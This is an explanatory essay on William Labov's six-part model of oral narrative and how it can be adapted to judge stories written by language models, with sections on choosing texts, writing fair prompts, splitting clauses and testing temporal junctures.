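# Labov's Six-Part Model of Narrative as a Test of Machine-Generated Stories

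## The six parts of a told story and where the model came from

Labov's model of narrative describes how people tell stories about things that happened to them. The American linguist William Labov (1927–2024) built it from recorded interviews, first with Joshua Waletzky in a 1967 paper and then alone in a 1972 book chapter. In its full form, the model divides a story into an abstract, an orientation, a complicating action, an evaluation, a resolution and a coda. Linguists made it for speech, but it can also be used to examine invented stories, including those written by a computer.

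A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Its sentences can be grammatical and follow smoothly from one another even when the events don't build toward anything and the reader finishes without knowing why anyone would tell the story. Labov's six parts give the reader more specific things to look for than general flatness.

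### Why a linguist collected stories

Labov came to storytelling through his research on how speech varies within a city. That research required the vernacular, the language people learn first and use among others who speak the same way. In *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972), Labov argued that this everyday speech gives linguists their most systematic evidence but is also the hardest to obtain, because people who know a linguist is recording them tend to speak carefully. He called this difficulty the Observer's Paradox, since the linguist wants to observe how people talk when nobody is observing them.

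In a 1997 essay, *Some Further Steps in Narrative Analysis*, Labov recalled that people monitored their speech in interviews, and that asking them for stories from their own lives had been the most effective of several partial solutions. He described his first work on narrative as a by-product of these field methods. One question that worked especially well was whether people had ever been "in serious danger of being killed" and, if so, what had happened. Someone who is reliving a bad moment stops monitoring how the words come out. Labov gave the example of a man who had been at the Maritime Academy in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine. The man began rather formally, with a rope "secured around me to keep me from falling". Then he remembered being up on the masthead, started sweating, and was soon "shakin' like a leaf".

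The question also obliges anyone who says yes to convince the interviewer that the danger was real, and a dull story will make the yes look false. Jacob Schissel, a retired postman on New York's Lower East Side, first answered no when Labov asked him in July 1963, then corrected himself: his brother had once put a knife in his head. In the version Labov (2013) printed in *Introduction to the language of life and death*, the brothers quarrelled a few days after their father's death, while the family was sitting shiva, the Jewish period of mourning. Schissel twisted his brother's arm, and when he let go, his brother took a knife from the table and stabbed him. The story ends at the doctor's, with the remark that "just about this much more" would have killed Schissel.

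Labov and Waletzky had already used this story in 1967, and they noticed that the doctor's sentence tells the listener both that Schissel survived and how close he came to dying. Their transcript differs slightly from the later one. In the 1967 version, the brother "sort of ran out of the yard" before the quarrel, but in the 2013 version he "saw a rat out in the yard", which explains what he had started talking about. A generated story avoids this kind of transcription error because it is already text.

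### The 1967 paper and its two functions

Most scholars of narrative had worked on myths, folk tales, epics and other products of long traditions. In *Narrative analysis*, Labov and Waletzky (1967) thought this was the wrong place to start, because after generations of retelling a story may be so far from its original use that nobody can now say what it was for. They proposed to begin with the simplest case, ordinary people reporting their own experience, and to study the form of these stories together with people's reasons for telling them.

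Labov and Waletzky drew on about 600 interviews from Martha's Vineyard, the Lower East Side, Central Harlem and exploratory work in several other places. They printed fourteen stories from speakers aged 10 to 72, none of whom had finished high school. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had analysed tales into large units of plot. Labov and Waletzky used a smaller unit, the clause (roughly a verb with its subject), and tested how far each clause could move within a story without changing the order of events.

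They called their analysis formal because they looked for recurring units in stories that differed on the surface, and functional because they explained those units by what a storyteller has to do. A story has a referential function, which is to report events and the people and places involved, and an evaluative function, which is to show why the events matter. *Oral versions of personal experience* (Johnstone, 2016), a survey of Labov's work on narrative and its influence, describes the evaluative function in terms of why the narrator is telling the story and why the audience should listen.

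A story can report a series of events without showing why they matter. Labov and Waletzky called this "empty or pointless narrative". In one of their examples, a speaker asked about the last cartoon he or she had seen told of a pig that somebody threw out into the rain. The pig took a boat, the boat went over, and a fisherman picked the pig up and brought it to shore. The story is clear, and twelve of its thirteen independent clauses are narrative clauses, which report events in order. But Labov and Waletzky found little reason to divide it anywhere, because no moment stands out as the peak of the trouble. Another speaker retold a long adventure about a man named Napoleon, a boy, a dog and a patch that radar could trace. Labov and Waletzky found the sequence of events detailed but the overall effect one of "confusion and pointlessness".

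They compared the Napoleon adventure with a child's account of a rock fight, in which the teller warns a friend named Calvin that he is going to bust his head and then does so. The contrast is striking, but it rests on very few stories and mixes two differences. The rock fight has evaluation and the adventure lacks it, but the rock fight also happened to the teller, while the adventure and the cartoon are second-hand. These examples therefore cannot show how much of the flatness comes from missing evaluation and how much from the teller's having had nothing at stake. This matters for generated stories because a language model has no first-hand experience to report.

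### The six parts

The 1967 paper lists five numbered parts of a narrative, from orientation to coda. Labov (1972) added the abstract in *The transformation of experience in narrative syntax*, although Johnstone credits it to the 1967 paper. In the 1972 chapter, Labov examined stories from children, adolescents and adults in south-central Harlem and asked what linguistic techniques they used to evaluate experience. Five of the six parts answer questions a listener might ask, and the coda ends the questions.

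The abstract is a clause or two at the beginning that sums up the story and answers the question "What was this about?" In conversation, the teller also uses it to ask for patience, since they are about to talk for longer than people normally may, and to suggest that the story will be worth the wait.

In the orientation, the teller says who was there, when and where the events took place, and what people were doing at the start. The orientation usually comes early, but a teller who has forgotten a detail can add it later.

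The complicating action answers the question "Then what happened?" by recounting events in the order they occurred. It is the only part that every narrative must have.

Evaluation answers "So what?" It shows the listener what is interesting, frightening or otherwise worth hearing in the events. Labov and Waletzky defined it as whatever reveals the narrator's attitude by making some parts of the story weigh more than others. It often gathers just before the resolution, where the teller holds up the action at its most tense point, but it can turn up anywhere. Labov (2010) noted that French and Spanish speakers have their own versions of the dismissive "So what?", and a storyteller who hears one has failed. (Computer scientists also use the word evaluation for testing a language model, which has nothing to do with Labov's term.)

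The resolution, which Labov also called the result, answers the question "What finally happened?" In 1967 Labov and Waletzky identified it as the events that follow the evaluation. If the evaluation comes last, the resolution and the evaluation coincide. Thirty years later Labov tied the resolution instead to the most reportable event, which is the least common event in the story and the one that most affects the people in it.

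The coda brings the listener back to the time of telling, which closes off the question "And what happened then?" It can be as short as "And that was that". Labov and Waletzky also quote a longer one, in which the narrator says that the man who once pulled him out of the water is now a detective in Union City, and that he still sees the man now and again.

Besides adding the abstract, Labov mainly changed the treatment of evaluation in 1972. Johnstone observes that Labov and Waletzky had treated evaluation mainly as a separate section of the story, although they allowed that a single word could carry it. Labov now detailed how a teller can stop the story to comment on it or convey the comment through the telling, for instance by repeating a phrase or mentioning what might have happened. A story can therefore have plenty of evaluation without a paragraph of reflection, and such a paragraph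 may not help if it is in the wrong place.

### A car in the snow

Johnstone illustrates the parts with a story that a middle-aged American woman told about skidding off a road. The story has 113 numbered lines, and Johnstone prints the first 49 and the last three.

| Part | Where it comes | What the teller does |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Line 1 | Offers to tell about "the lesser of the two evils" |
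| Orientation | Mostly lines 2–22 | Places the events in the first week of December, when Pete was in the hospital; she and Grandma have left the hospital and are driving along and chatting, about a mile south of South Whitley |
| Complicating action | Lines 23–40 | The car starts to slide, she brakes, it goes up an embankment, she thinks of Grandma, it comes down, spins and stops |
| Evaluation | Throughout | "there was nothing I could do to control it"; the embankment was "at least six foot" high; all she could say was "OH MY GOD" |
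| Resolution | After the car has stopped | Grandma is unhurt, but the car is damaged |
| Coda | Line 113 | "and of course then the fender had to be replaced" |

Between the two printed passages, the woman drives into town, where neighbours notice that the car's license plate is missing. A policeman goes back with her to look for it, and they find it far from where it had been.

The labels fit well, and the story is plainly the kind Labov had in mind, but a few of the labels are open to argument. Labov's 1997 definition requires an abstract to report the whole sequence of events. "The lesser of the two evils" reports none of the events; a listener learns only that something bad is coming and that something worse exists. Schissel's opening remark about his brother and the knife fits the definition much better. Johnstone also counts "the lesser of the two evils" as evaluation, because it compares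 what happened with something else, so one line belongs to two parts. The light wet snow and the unfrozen ground look like orientation, but she lists them as evaluation too, under the heading of extra detail.

The coda is the most doubtful label. Replacing a fender is one more past event, so a reader could reasonably call it the end of the resolution. But the words "of course then" make it sound as if the speaker is wrapping up, and Johnstone allows a coda either to announce the end or to connect the story with the present. It still brings the listener back to the present less firmly than the line about the detective in Union City does. Two careful readers could label this story differently and both understand the model.

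### Two meanings of "narrative"

Labov used the word narrative in two senses. In the narrow sense, a narrative needs only two clauses whose order matters. Johnstone's example is "I punched this boy / and he punched me." If the clauses are reversed, the other boy started the fight. In a slightly longer example from Labov and Waletzky, a speaker who was asked about a bad beating said that he or she knew a boy named Harry, that another boy threw a bottle at Harry's head, and that Harry needed seven stitches. This is a narrative because the stitches have to follow the bottle. "I laughed and laughed at him" is not one, because swapping the two laughs changes nothing.

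In the wider sense, a narrative is what Labov called "complete" or "fully formed", with orientation, evaluation and the other parts added to the ordered events. Johnstone points out that Labov never fixed a single definition, that some later researchers reserved the word "story" for the fuller kind, and that many others used one term for both. What a test of generated stories would measure depends on which definition it uses. A language model meets the narrower one as soon as it writes that a woman opened a door and walked in. Whether it writes fully formed narratives is harder to establish, and a test that found only ordered events in its output would show very little.

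### The idea of comparing stories

Labov and Waletzky were interested in comparing stories. They drew what they called the normal form of a narrative as a diamond. The orientation and complication go up one side, the evaluation suspends the action at the top, the resolution comes down the other side, and the coda leads back to the moment when somebody asked for the story. They wrote that how closely a story approaches this form is "a significant fact about that narrative", and perhaps the most significant one for whether it does what the teller needs. They added that speakers with greater verbal ability more often produced the whole diamond, but gave no figures. They ended by saying they were beginning to analyse the "relative effectiveness and completeness" of stories among different groups of people.

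The idea of using the model as a test comes from that phrase. According to Johnstone, later researchers used the method to compare the storytelling of social groups and to measure how children's skill develops, but few took it up as a formal way to judge the quality of adults' stories. Labov himself became cautious, writing in 1997 that discussion of narrative "rarely allows us to prove anything", unlike his quantitative work on how languages change. He took his most important evidence from how audiences reacted when he retold the stories.

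Words such as "normal" and "complete" also sound more judgmental than Labov may have intended. Johnstone thinks they misled some readers into treating every departure from the pattern as a counterexample, when stories from other settings should differ if form follows function. Labov and Waletzky limited their conclusions to the communities they had studied. Teachers have since applied the parts to literature. UMass Boston's *Worksheet 8.2 Narrative Structure and Syntax in Literature* has students look for "whether and where" each one appears in a literary text, which allows for a part to be absent.

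Some missing parts matter more than others. Krifka's *Mündliches Erzählen* ("Oral Storytelling"), a set of German lecture slides, marks the abstract, the evaluation and the coda as optional. This seems right for the abstract and the coda, since plenty of good stories have neither. But Labov and Waletzky regarded stories of personal experience without evaluation as exceptional, and held that such stories lack structural definition because the listener cannot tell the complication from the result. A generated story may be sound even if it stops after its last event, but if it gives no event more weight than any other, it has the same problem as the story of the pig.

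## Choosing texts that the test can fairly judge

Labov built his model on interview stories told by people who had no reputation as storytellers and were trying to give a serious account of the most important things that had happened to them. The interviewer listened with interest, and the stories were essentially monologues. A chatbot's story about a lighthouse keeper is also a monologue, but its events never happened to anyone. Anyone who wants to test it with the six parts first has to decide how much that difference matters.

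### A story without a biography

In 1997 Labov defined a narrative of personal experience as a report whose clauses follow the order of the original events, and he required those events to have "entered into the biography of the speaker". This excludes the account of someone who leans out of a window and describes a passing parade, because even if the account follows the order of events, the parade was not part of the speaker's own life. Events that enter a speaker's biography have already gained emotional and social weight by the time the speaker tells them.

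A language model has no biography, so nothing it writes strictly meets Labov's definition of narrative. But Labov called the definition an "arbitrary segregation" of one sense of narrative, useful for technical purposes. He wrote in the same essay that the 1967 framework had also helped people study folk tales, avant-garde novels and therapeutic interviews. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the analysis need a teller who was present at the events than to exclude machine-generated stories altogether.

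Events can have an order even if they never happened. "She opened the door and the dog ran out" puts two events in order whether or not the dog ever existed. Clauses in an invented story can also do the same jobs as clauses in a true one. Labov defined evaluation in 1997 as information about what an event means for "human needs and desires", and invented characters can have both. The most reportable event only has to stand out from the other events in the same story. Anyone applying the model to fiction mainly has to allow for differences in time and viewpoint, because Labov found no flashbacks in spoken stories of personal experience, while fiction writers use them freely and move between characters' minds.

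Credibility is harder to use with fiction. Labov defines it as the extent to which listeners believe the events happened as the narrator described them. In a serious story, credibility falls as reportability rises, because people are less likely to believe unusual events. The teller then has to work harder to convince them, and one who fails loses standing and may struggle to get a hearing next time. None of this applies to a novelist who invents a flood. Labov set aside jokes, tall tales and dreams because listeners don't take them as claims about what happened.

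A true story also leaves things out, and a listener can ask about them. In the main example in the 1997 essay, Harold Shambaugh told Labov how a Norwegian sailor had cut his throat in a bar in Buenos Aires. Shambaugh's story ended with another man telling him about the wound. Labov asked what happened next, and learned that the knife had missed the jugular vein and that one of Shambaugh's friends had killed the sailor by hitting him with a chair. Shambaugh had not thought the death was part of the story. If a reader asks a chatbot what happened after its story ended, the chatbot will write more story.

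### Fiction, personas and retellings

For fiction, the nearest substitute for credibility is plausibility within the story. A reader can ask whether the main event could have happened to these people, given what the story has already established about them. Labov did not propose this adaptation, but it keeps the relevant part of his idea, which is that an extraordinary event needs preparation. For example, a dragon that would be acceptable in the first line may ruin the story if it first appears in the last.

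First-person stories told in a persona are the easiest to misjudge because they look most like Labov's material. Holliday (2026) observed in *Working with ChatGPT* that when ChatGPT writes an ethnographic description of an intercultural encounter, its way of describing gives a false impression of direct experience. The same is likely to happen when a prompt asks a model to write as a retired miner or a nurse on a night shift. Details of smell and weather may well work as evaluation in such a story, but they are not evidence that anyone lived through the events. It is safest to treat the text as fiction with a narrator.

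A consistent persona does not guarantee a well-made story either. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had language models write long first-person life stories from personality profiles, then had other models infer the personality scores from the stories. The inferred scores correlated with the originals at 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the stories did convey the personalities. But the study had no life stories written by people from the same population, so it could not show how the generated ones differed from them in quality or structure. The stories also ran to 24 turns and covered a whole life, whereas Labov's six parts describe the telling of one episode. A tester would have to divide such a text into episodes first.

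When a user supplies real events and asks a model to retell them, the story has a real biography behind it, the user's. Its credibility then depends on its fidelity to the user's account, which a tester can check by comparing the events in the two. If the model adds an event, that is an error, even if it gives the story a better climax. Johnstone reports an objection by Briggs and Hopper that people impose a neat sequence of events on experience when they tell it. The user's account is therefore already a selection, and the tester can compare the retelling only with that account, not with the events themselves.

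The retelling can also lose the point of a story while keeping all its events. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal stories, uses a sample of 300 first-person accounts and treats hedging, repetition and emotional detail as possible signs of how narrators relate to what happened to them. Repetition is also one of Labov's means of evaluation, so a model that removes it may remove what showed why the story mattered. The tester should therefore label the user's version too, to check whether it contained any evaluation for the model to lose.

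### Stories that do not fit

Some critics think Labov's kind of story has had far too much attention. *Thinking big with small stories in narrative and identity analysis* describes a "striking consensus" in the data of narrative research, which are mostly stories about single past events from the speaker's own life that the listener did not share. Bamberg and Georgakopoulou, in *Small stories as a new perspective in narrative and identity analysis*, offer "small stories" as an antidote. The term covers talk about events that are still going on, have yet to happen or may never happen, as well as passing references to stories everyone knows and refusals to tell a story.

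Johnstone gives an example from a conversation in Greek. Two girls are working out what will happen when a group of boys sees them. One boy will invite them for coffee, another will ask them to sit down, the girls will say that they don't want to impose, and he will insist. The girls succeed in agreeing on what to expect, and their account has characters, dialogue and a clear order, but none of its events has happened. Under Labov's rules, a clause counts as complicating action only if it presents an event as real, so this conversation would have no complicating action.

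According to Johnstone, Labov replied in 2013 that "big" stories are neither uncommon nor unnatural in everyday life. That is a good reason to study them, but a small story is still not a failed big one, so a tester should leave small stories out instead of giving them low marks. The objection is much weaker when somebody has asked a model for a story about a past event, since that is a request for a big story.

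According to Johnstone, the most widespread criticism of Labov is that he analysed only what the narrator said. Other people in a conversation may supply part of a story, dispute it or help decide what it means. Carbon (2003), in *Conversational Narrative*, tried several methods on recordings of spontaneous French conversation and found that Labov's could not deal adequately with stories that several people shaped together. It also excluded some accounts she thought worth analysing, because they lacked a temporal juncture. A method by Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps, who look at how a story works within a conversation, suited the recordings better overall. But it required more background on the speakers than Carbon had, and left some judgments, such as a story's moral stance, open to interpretation. She recommended combining the two approaches.

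Labov conceded much of this in 1997, when he wrote that stories told to support a point in competitive talk are often fragmented and "may require a different approach". Some conversations with chatbots clearly require one too. *No, I don't think you mentioned that before* (Georgakopoulou, 2025) follows a story of betrayal that the researcher developed with ChatGPT over five months. The chatbot first replied with generic counselling talk, but later the two were telling the story and judging the people in it together. This is one researcher's record of her own chats, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why a tester cannot score the chatbot's turns from a long conversation as its story and needs texts that a model wrote in a single reply.

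Habitual and hypothetical narratives cause a different difficulty because they may be full of evaluation but have no complicating action in Labov's sense. Habitual narratives tell what used to happen, as when someone says the pipes froze every winter and their father would go down to the cellar with a candle. Johnstone cites Isolda Carranza's finding that these accounts can make a point about what the past meant, even though they contain no events tied to a single moment. Hypothetical stories, such as one about what would have happened if the candle had gone out, can do so too.

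A generated story can drift towards this form even when nobody asked for it. In *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, Ghosal (2026) studied stories about migrants that ChatGPT wrote in English and Bengali. The stories strung together similar episodes, with only weak causal links, to establish that a character was innocent or corrupt. Ghosal calls this "overnarration". The stories were rage bait, writing meant to make people angry, so the request may partly explain the pattern. How a tester should treat such a text depends on the prompt, since a string of similar episodes is a reasonable answer to "What was your childhood like?" but a poor one to "Tell me about the day you left."

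Communities also differ in what they expect from a story. *Extending Labov and Waletzky* draws on a comparison of Japanese and white families, in which Japanese children often put several similar experiences into one short account, whereas Labov's model calls for a single event told at length. Researchers studying American classrooms have described children who connect episodes by theme, and teachers who mistook this for a failure to stick to the point. Circumstances can matter as much as upbringing. Johnstone mentions Anna De Fina's work on people who had crossed borders in secret and had trouble saying when and where things took place. A scorer who took marks off for thin orientation would be penalising these people for accurately reporting that they had been lost.

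Johnstone's defence of the words "normal" and "complete" works well for describing stories but less well for testing them. Giving marks for each part turns those words back into value judgments, whatever Labov intended. The practical remedy is to collect stories from people in the community whose style the model is supposed to use, and to take those as the standard.

### Written stories and news reports

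Labov derived the six parts from spoken stories, but generated stories are written. Pelclová (2014), in *Vernacular Narratives*, tested whether the parts also fit written stories by analysing 48 students' stories from a stylistics class at a Czech university. The students, who had not been told about Labov's parts, had 10 to 15 minutes to describe what they had done between leaving school the day before and going to bed. They wrote the story in the first person and then rewrote it in the third.

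All 48 stories had an orientation, a complicating action and a resolution. Eight had all six parts, and another 27 lacked only the abstract and the coda. Those omissions make sense, because a student whose teacher has asked for a story already has a reader, as does a chatbot responding to a prompt.

Pelclová expected the students to leave out evaluation, since they were writing about ordinary afternoons, but 47 of the 48 stories had some. However, her standard was generous. One student went home, downloaded a bachelor's thesis, read it "with disgust" and went out determined to get drunk. Pelclová counted the disgust as evaluation, which seems right, but she also counted the verb in "I proceeded". By that standard it would be hard to write a story without evaluation. She also acknowledged that the students' texts might lack a main point, which evaluation is supposed to supply. Her study is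 good evidence that a reader can find Labov's parts in everyday writing, but it also suggests that a test that only checks whether each part is present will pass nearly everything.

In 21 of the 48 pairs, the changes the student made for the third-person version affected Labov's parts, always by adding evaluation, orientation or both. One student explained that the story was no longer about them, so they had to say more about the character. A tester who compares a model's third-person fiction with people's first-person stories could therefore mistake an effect of the pronoun for a difference between people and machines.

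Researchers studying news had to change the model much more. *CompRes* (Levi, Mor and colleagues, 2020) labelled 1,099 sentences from 29 news articles, and *Detecting Narrative Elements in Informational Text* (Levi, Mor and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 2,209 sentences from 46 articles. Some news reports are too short to contain a full Labovian story, and some long ones move back and forth between several stories. The researchers dropped the abstract, orientation, evaluation and coda, redefined the complicating action and resolution, and added a part of their own called success. A sentence could have any combination of the three labels, or none.

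| Label | In Labov's 1997 essay | In the 2022 news scheme | Share of news sentences | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | A clause that reports the next event | An event, series of events or situation that points to a problem or tension | 49% | 0.79 |
| Resolution | The complicating actions after the most reportable event | A release of tension, or any improvement in or way of coping with a real or hypothetical situation | 24% | 0.65 |
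| Success | No equivalent | An achievement or desirable outcome | 14% | 0.70 |

Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. These values are fairly high, but they are weak evidence of how well readers would agree on Labov's own categories. The labellers started from a computer's suggestions, which they could accept or change, and this may have brought their answers closer together. More importantly, Labov's category names now cover different things. In the 2020 set, a warning that America would lose access to military bases in Europe is labelled complication. Labov would have called it evaluation, because it concerns something that has not happened. In another article, a health official's hope that the worst of an epidemic had passed was labelled partly as resolution.

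A tester could use the news scheme on generated news reports, but the result would be about problems and remedies. It would not show whether a model can tell a story in Labov's sense, and the two kinds of score should not be put on the same scale.

### Writing the prompt

Much of the unfairness can come from the prompt, which is also the easiest thing to fix. A dataset by Raipola, Mäkelä and colleagues, in *LLM generated narrative responses to minimal story prompts*, is a good starting point. In November 2025 they gave four commercial chatbots the scenario "Someone makes a mistake" and asked for about 250 words. They used three wordings, ran each one five times per chatbot, and kept all 60 texts regardless of quality. The scenario contains a disturbance but leaves the people, the place, the stakes and the ending to the model.

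A prompt for Labov's test should also ask for one past event. Pelclová's students had to cover everything from the end of school until bedtime, which invites a list, so it is hard to fault a student for writing one. "Someone makes a mistake" is narrower, but a model could still answer it with a man who makes the same mistake every day, which the words "one occasion" would rule out.

The texts should all be about the same length, because a longer text has more room for every part and would tend to score higher on a count of parts. About 250 words is reasonable for everyday stories. The 300 accounts in *Voice Under Revision* averaged 244 words, although its sample left out anything under 150. A story can also be shorter, as Shambaugh's was at only twelve lines.

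The prompt should not name the six parts. Some published prompts supply them as a template, which tests whether a model can follow instructions. A prompt can also give a part away without naming it. Raipola and colleagues asked for a "compelling" story in one prompt because they wanted to see what each chatbot would do to hold attention. In a test of evaluation that word is a hint, so their plainer "Tell a story" is better. Similarly, a prompt that specifies a fishing village in 1950 and two brothers already supplies much of the orientation. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines which features of a story each prompt affects, so that a similarity the prompt asked for is not mistaken for a habit of the models. A tester can do this for Labov's parts by noting, before generating any stories, which parts the prompt partly supplies.

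Human writers should get the same prompt as the models. *StoryScope* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine fiction, used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human stories, then had five other models write from those prompts. This matches the subjects of the stories well, but the human authors had never seen the prompts and had been free to write whatever they liked, so a difference in structure might come from that freedom. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) avoided this problem in its second round by giving crowdworkers and five models the same detailed instructions for telling a story from film images. The human stories still scored highest for coherence, and different instructions could no longer explain the gap.

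The people should invent their stories too. If they write about their own lives while the model makes something up, the comparison repeats the weakness in Labov and Waletzky's examples, where the flat stories were also the second-hand ones. A prompt such as "In about 250 words, tell a made-up story about one occasion when someone made a mistake" would give both the same task. The tester should give the model this prompt from a new account, since ChatGPT can bring details from earlier conversations into its replies. A second group of people could write true stories of the same length, which would give some idea of how much first-hand experience adds.

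## Dividing the text into clauses and checking the order of events

A tester can start by putting each clause of a story on its own line and looking for events whose order matters. This work is slow and mostly grammatical, and it comes before assigning each clause to one of the six parts. It shows whether anything happens in the text, because it is easy to miss that nothing does when the prose is fluent.

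### Splitting the text

*Ordinary events* (Labov, 2014) uses a layout that works well for dividing a story into clauses. Each independent clause gets its own letter and line, and any dependent clause with a tensed verb is indented beneath it. In the story Labov analysed there, a woman comes home to find her sick husband's chair empty. The line "She never thought anything aboot it" has its reason, "because it was too warm", indented beneath it, and the two count as one unit.

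A subordinate clause stays with its main clause because moving it doesn't change the order of events. Peterson and McCabe (1983), who studied stories that children in rural Ohio told about their own lives, give the example "while we were there, we played ball". Swapping the two halves doesn't change the meaning because "while" already shows that the children played during their time there.

Verbs joined by "and" usually count as separate clauses. Labov and Waletzky split "I packed up and got out" into two clauses, but would not split "You try and get it", where "and get" just means "to get". A side remark also doesn't need to be its own clause. *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (Watahiki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) treats a sentence about a mother's Sunday walks as one clause even if the speaker interrupts it to say that she taught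 at a high school.

Phrases without a tensed verb, such as "slamming the door behind him", also stay with the main clause. Fiction writers often put events in such phrases, and the tester's count leaves out those events. If the slammed door matters to the story, the tester can note it beside the line.

A computer can do much of the splitting. *Exploring aspects of similarity between spoken personal narratives* (2020) used a program that kept each independent clause together with its dependent clause, and divided 594 recorded stories into 10,296 clauses, about 17 per story. On other stories that trained people had already split, the program's division differed from theirs by at most one clause. People also agree well at this stage. Three labellers using the rules of Watahiki and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.80.

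Quoted speech is harder to divide. When a character speaks, that is an event, whatever the words are about. In 1997 Labov divided speeches into separate acts. He gave "Go away" and "I don't even wanna fool with ya" a line each and supplied an extra "I said" for the second, though he admitted in a note that the speaker could have said them in either order. In fictional dialogue, his method would turn every sentence of a long speech into a new event. It is better to count an uninterrupted speech as one clause and split it only if something changes partway through, as when a character refuses an offer and then accepts it.

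### Labov's definitions and the reversal check

After dividing the text into clauses, the tester swaps neighbouring clauses and checks whether the events now seem to happen in a different order. The terms used for this test come from Labov's 1997 essay.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Temporal juncture | A break between two clauses whose reversal changes the order in which the listener takes the events to have happened |
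| Sequential clause | A clause that can be one element of a temporal juncture |
| Narrative clause | A sequential clause, which is the head, with all the subordinate clauses that depend on it |
| Range | The set of narrative clauses between the first temporal juncture before a narrative clause and the next one after it |
| Free clause | A clause about a condition that holds true during the entire narrative |
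| Bound clause | An independent clause with a range of zero |
| Restricted clause | A narrative clause with a range greater than zero |

Labov wrote a clause's range as the number of earlier narrative clauses it overlaps in time and the number of later ones. He left free clauses out of both counts. A text needs only one temporal juncture to be a narrative in Labov's narrow sense.

The tester may need to replace pronouns and words like "there" before swapping clauses. Labov and Waletzky noticed that "Scoutmaster was up there" would be a strange way to open a story, but only because nobody would know where "there" was. If "at the pier" replaced it, the clause could come first without changing the order of events. Free clauses between two events don't remove the juncture, so the tester compares each event with the next one, even if a paragraph about the weather separates them.

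Sometimes either order seems possible. In one of the 1967 stories, a mother gives her son some money and tells him to buy a bushel of peaches. She may have handed over the money while she was speaking. For doubtful cases, Peterson and McCabe assumed that the child had told the events in the right order. That assumption is sensible for reconstructing what happened to a child, but a check on whether order matters should not mark a juncture when either order is possible.

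### Why negatives, modals and futures don't count

Labov limited English sequential clauses to verbs in the simple past, the past progressive, or the present tense used for past events ("so this guy comes up to me"). He excluded other forms because a narrative reports real events. "She might leave", "she will leave" and "she did not leave" report no departure, so there is no event to put in order. Peterson and McCabe treat negatives in much the same way. When a boy says of a car that "it didn't stop in time", they assign the remark to the same moment as his statement that the car was going so fast.

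Labov had been less strict in 1967, when he and Waletzky gave a fixed place in the sequence to "we couldn't find anything", from a search along a creek, even though it contains a modal and a negative. That makes sense because the men did search, and the search failed at a particular point. The later rule is clearer, but it makes the result depend partly on wording. Watahiki and colleagues count a clause about an existing state as narrative if the narrator discovers the state at that moment, as when someone looks closely at a cat and sees that its pupils are still wide open. By that reasoning, "she saw that the chair was empty" reports an event but "he wasn't in the chair" doesn't, although the reader learns the same thing from both.

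The 1997 definitions also have no category for a clause like "She did not answer him." It cannot be a narrative clause, so it cannot be restricted, but it isn't free either, because it holds at only one point in the story. Labov and Waletzky would have called it restricted, as they did a boy's clause saying that his scoutmaster paid him no attention. A tester can do the same, as long as the clause isn't counted as an event. Excluding it from the count doesn't make it a flaw, since clauses like this often serve as evaluation.

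### The story of the Norwegian sailor

Harold Shambaugh's story about the bar in Buenos Aires has eleven lettered clauses. The table paraphrases them and gives Labov's own coding.

| Clause | What Shambaugh reports | Earlier clauses overlapped | Later clauses overlapped | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | He is sitting at a table, drinking | 0 | 2 | Restricted |
| b | A Norwegian sailor comes over | 1 | 0 | Restricted |
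| c | The sailor keeps complaining that Shambaugh is sitting with his woman | 0 | 0 | Bound |
| d | Everyone else at the table is a shipmate | – | – | Free |
| e | Shambaugh turns around | 0 | 0 | Bound |
| f | He shoves the sailor | 0 | 0 | Bound |
| g | He tells the sailor to go away | 0 | 0 | Bound |
| h | He says he doesn't even want to bother with him | 0 | 0 | Bound |
| i | The next thing he knows, he is on the floor, covered in blood | 0 | 2 | Restricted |
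| j | A man tells him not to move his head | 1 | 0 | Restricted |
| k | The man tells him that his throat is cut | 0 | 0 | Bound |

Shambaugh goes on sitting and drinking while the sailor arrives and complains, so (a) overlaps (b) and (c). It doesn't overlap (e), because by then he is no longer just sitting there. Therefore, only a juncture between a clause and another clause can limit the first clause's range. Otherwise, the range of (a) would stop at the juncture between (b) and (c).

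Labov's coding is inconsistent. If (a) overlaps (c), then (c) must overlap (a), yet he gives (c) a zero and calls it bound. The same problem occurs with (i) and (k). Correcting both would make (c) and (k) restricted and leave only (e) to (h) bound. Labov had doubts about those four too, and left open whether the turn, the shove and the first words happened in exactly that order.

The story still clearly passes, because it needs only one secure juncture and has several. For example, if (i) moves in front of (f), Shambaugh shoves the sailor after waking up on the floor in his own blood, which is a different story. However, a list of clauses can omit a story's central event. No clause here reports the cutting, so a reader has to infer it from (i) and (k).

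### The older method

Labov and Waletzky's 1967 method was more laborious because they tried each clause in every position in the story, not just swapped with its neighbours. A clause's displacement set consisted of the clause itself and all the clauses it could change places with.

In one short example, a young man is running from a group of attackers. He says that "they was catchin' up to me", that he crossed the street, and that he tripped. The attackers are catching up the whole time, so that clause can go anywhere, and its set contains all three clauses. The clause about crossing the street can come before or after the one about the attackers, but not after the fall, so its set contains those two. The clause about the fall cannot move, so it is the only one in its set. Two clauses have a juncture between them if neither belongs to the other's set, as with crossing and tripping.

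A longer example shows how much interpretation this can take. A boy tells how he got cramps during a race at a pier and shouted for help. The other boys didn't believe him, and he started going down. He then says that the scoutmaster was up there and was watching him, "but he didn't pay me no attention either". Labov and Waletzky decided that the watching could not have begun before the shout, mainly because of the word "either", which links the scoutmaster's inattention to that of the boys, who had ignored the shout.

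Labov and Waletzky then moved the free and restricted clauses as early as possible and merged the interchangeable ones, which reduced the boy's nineteen clauses to ten units. They called the result the primary sequence. Comparing it with the story as the boy told it shows what he held back. He could have mentioned the scoutmaster much earlier, but he waited until the point in the story where he was sinking. Labov and Waletzky took such delays as a formal sign of evaluation.

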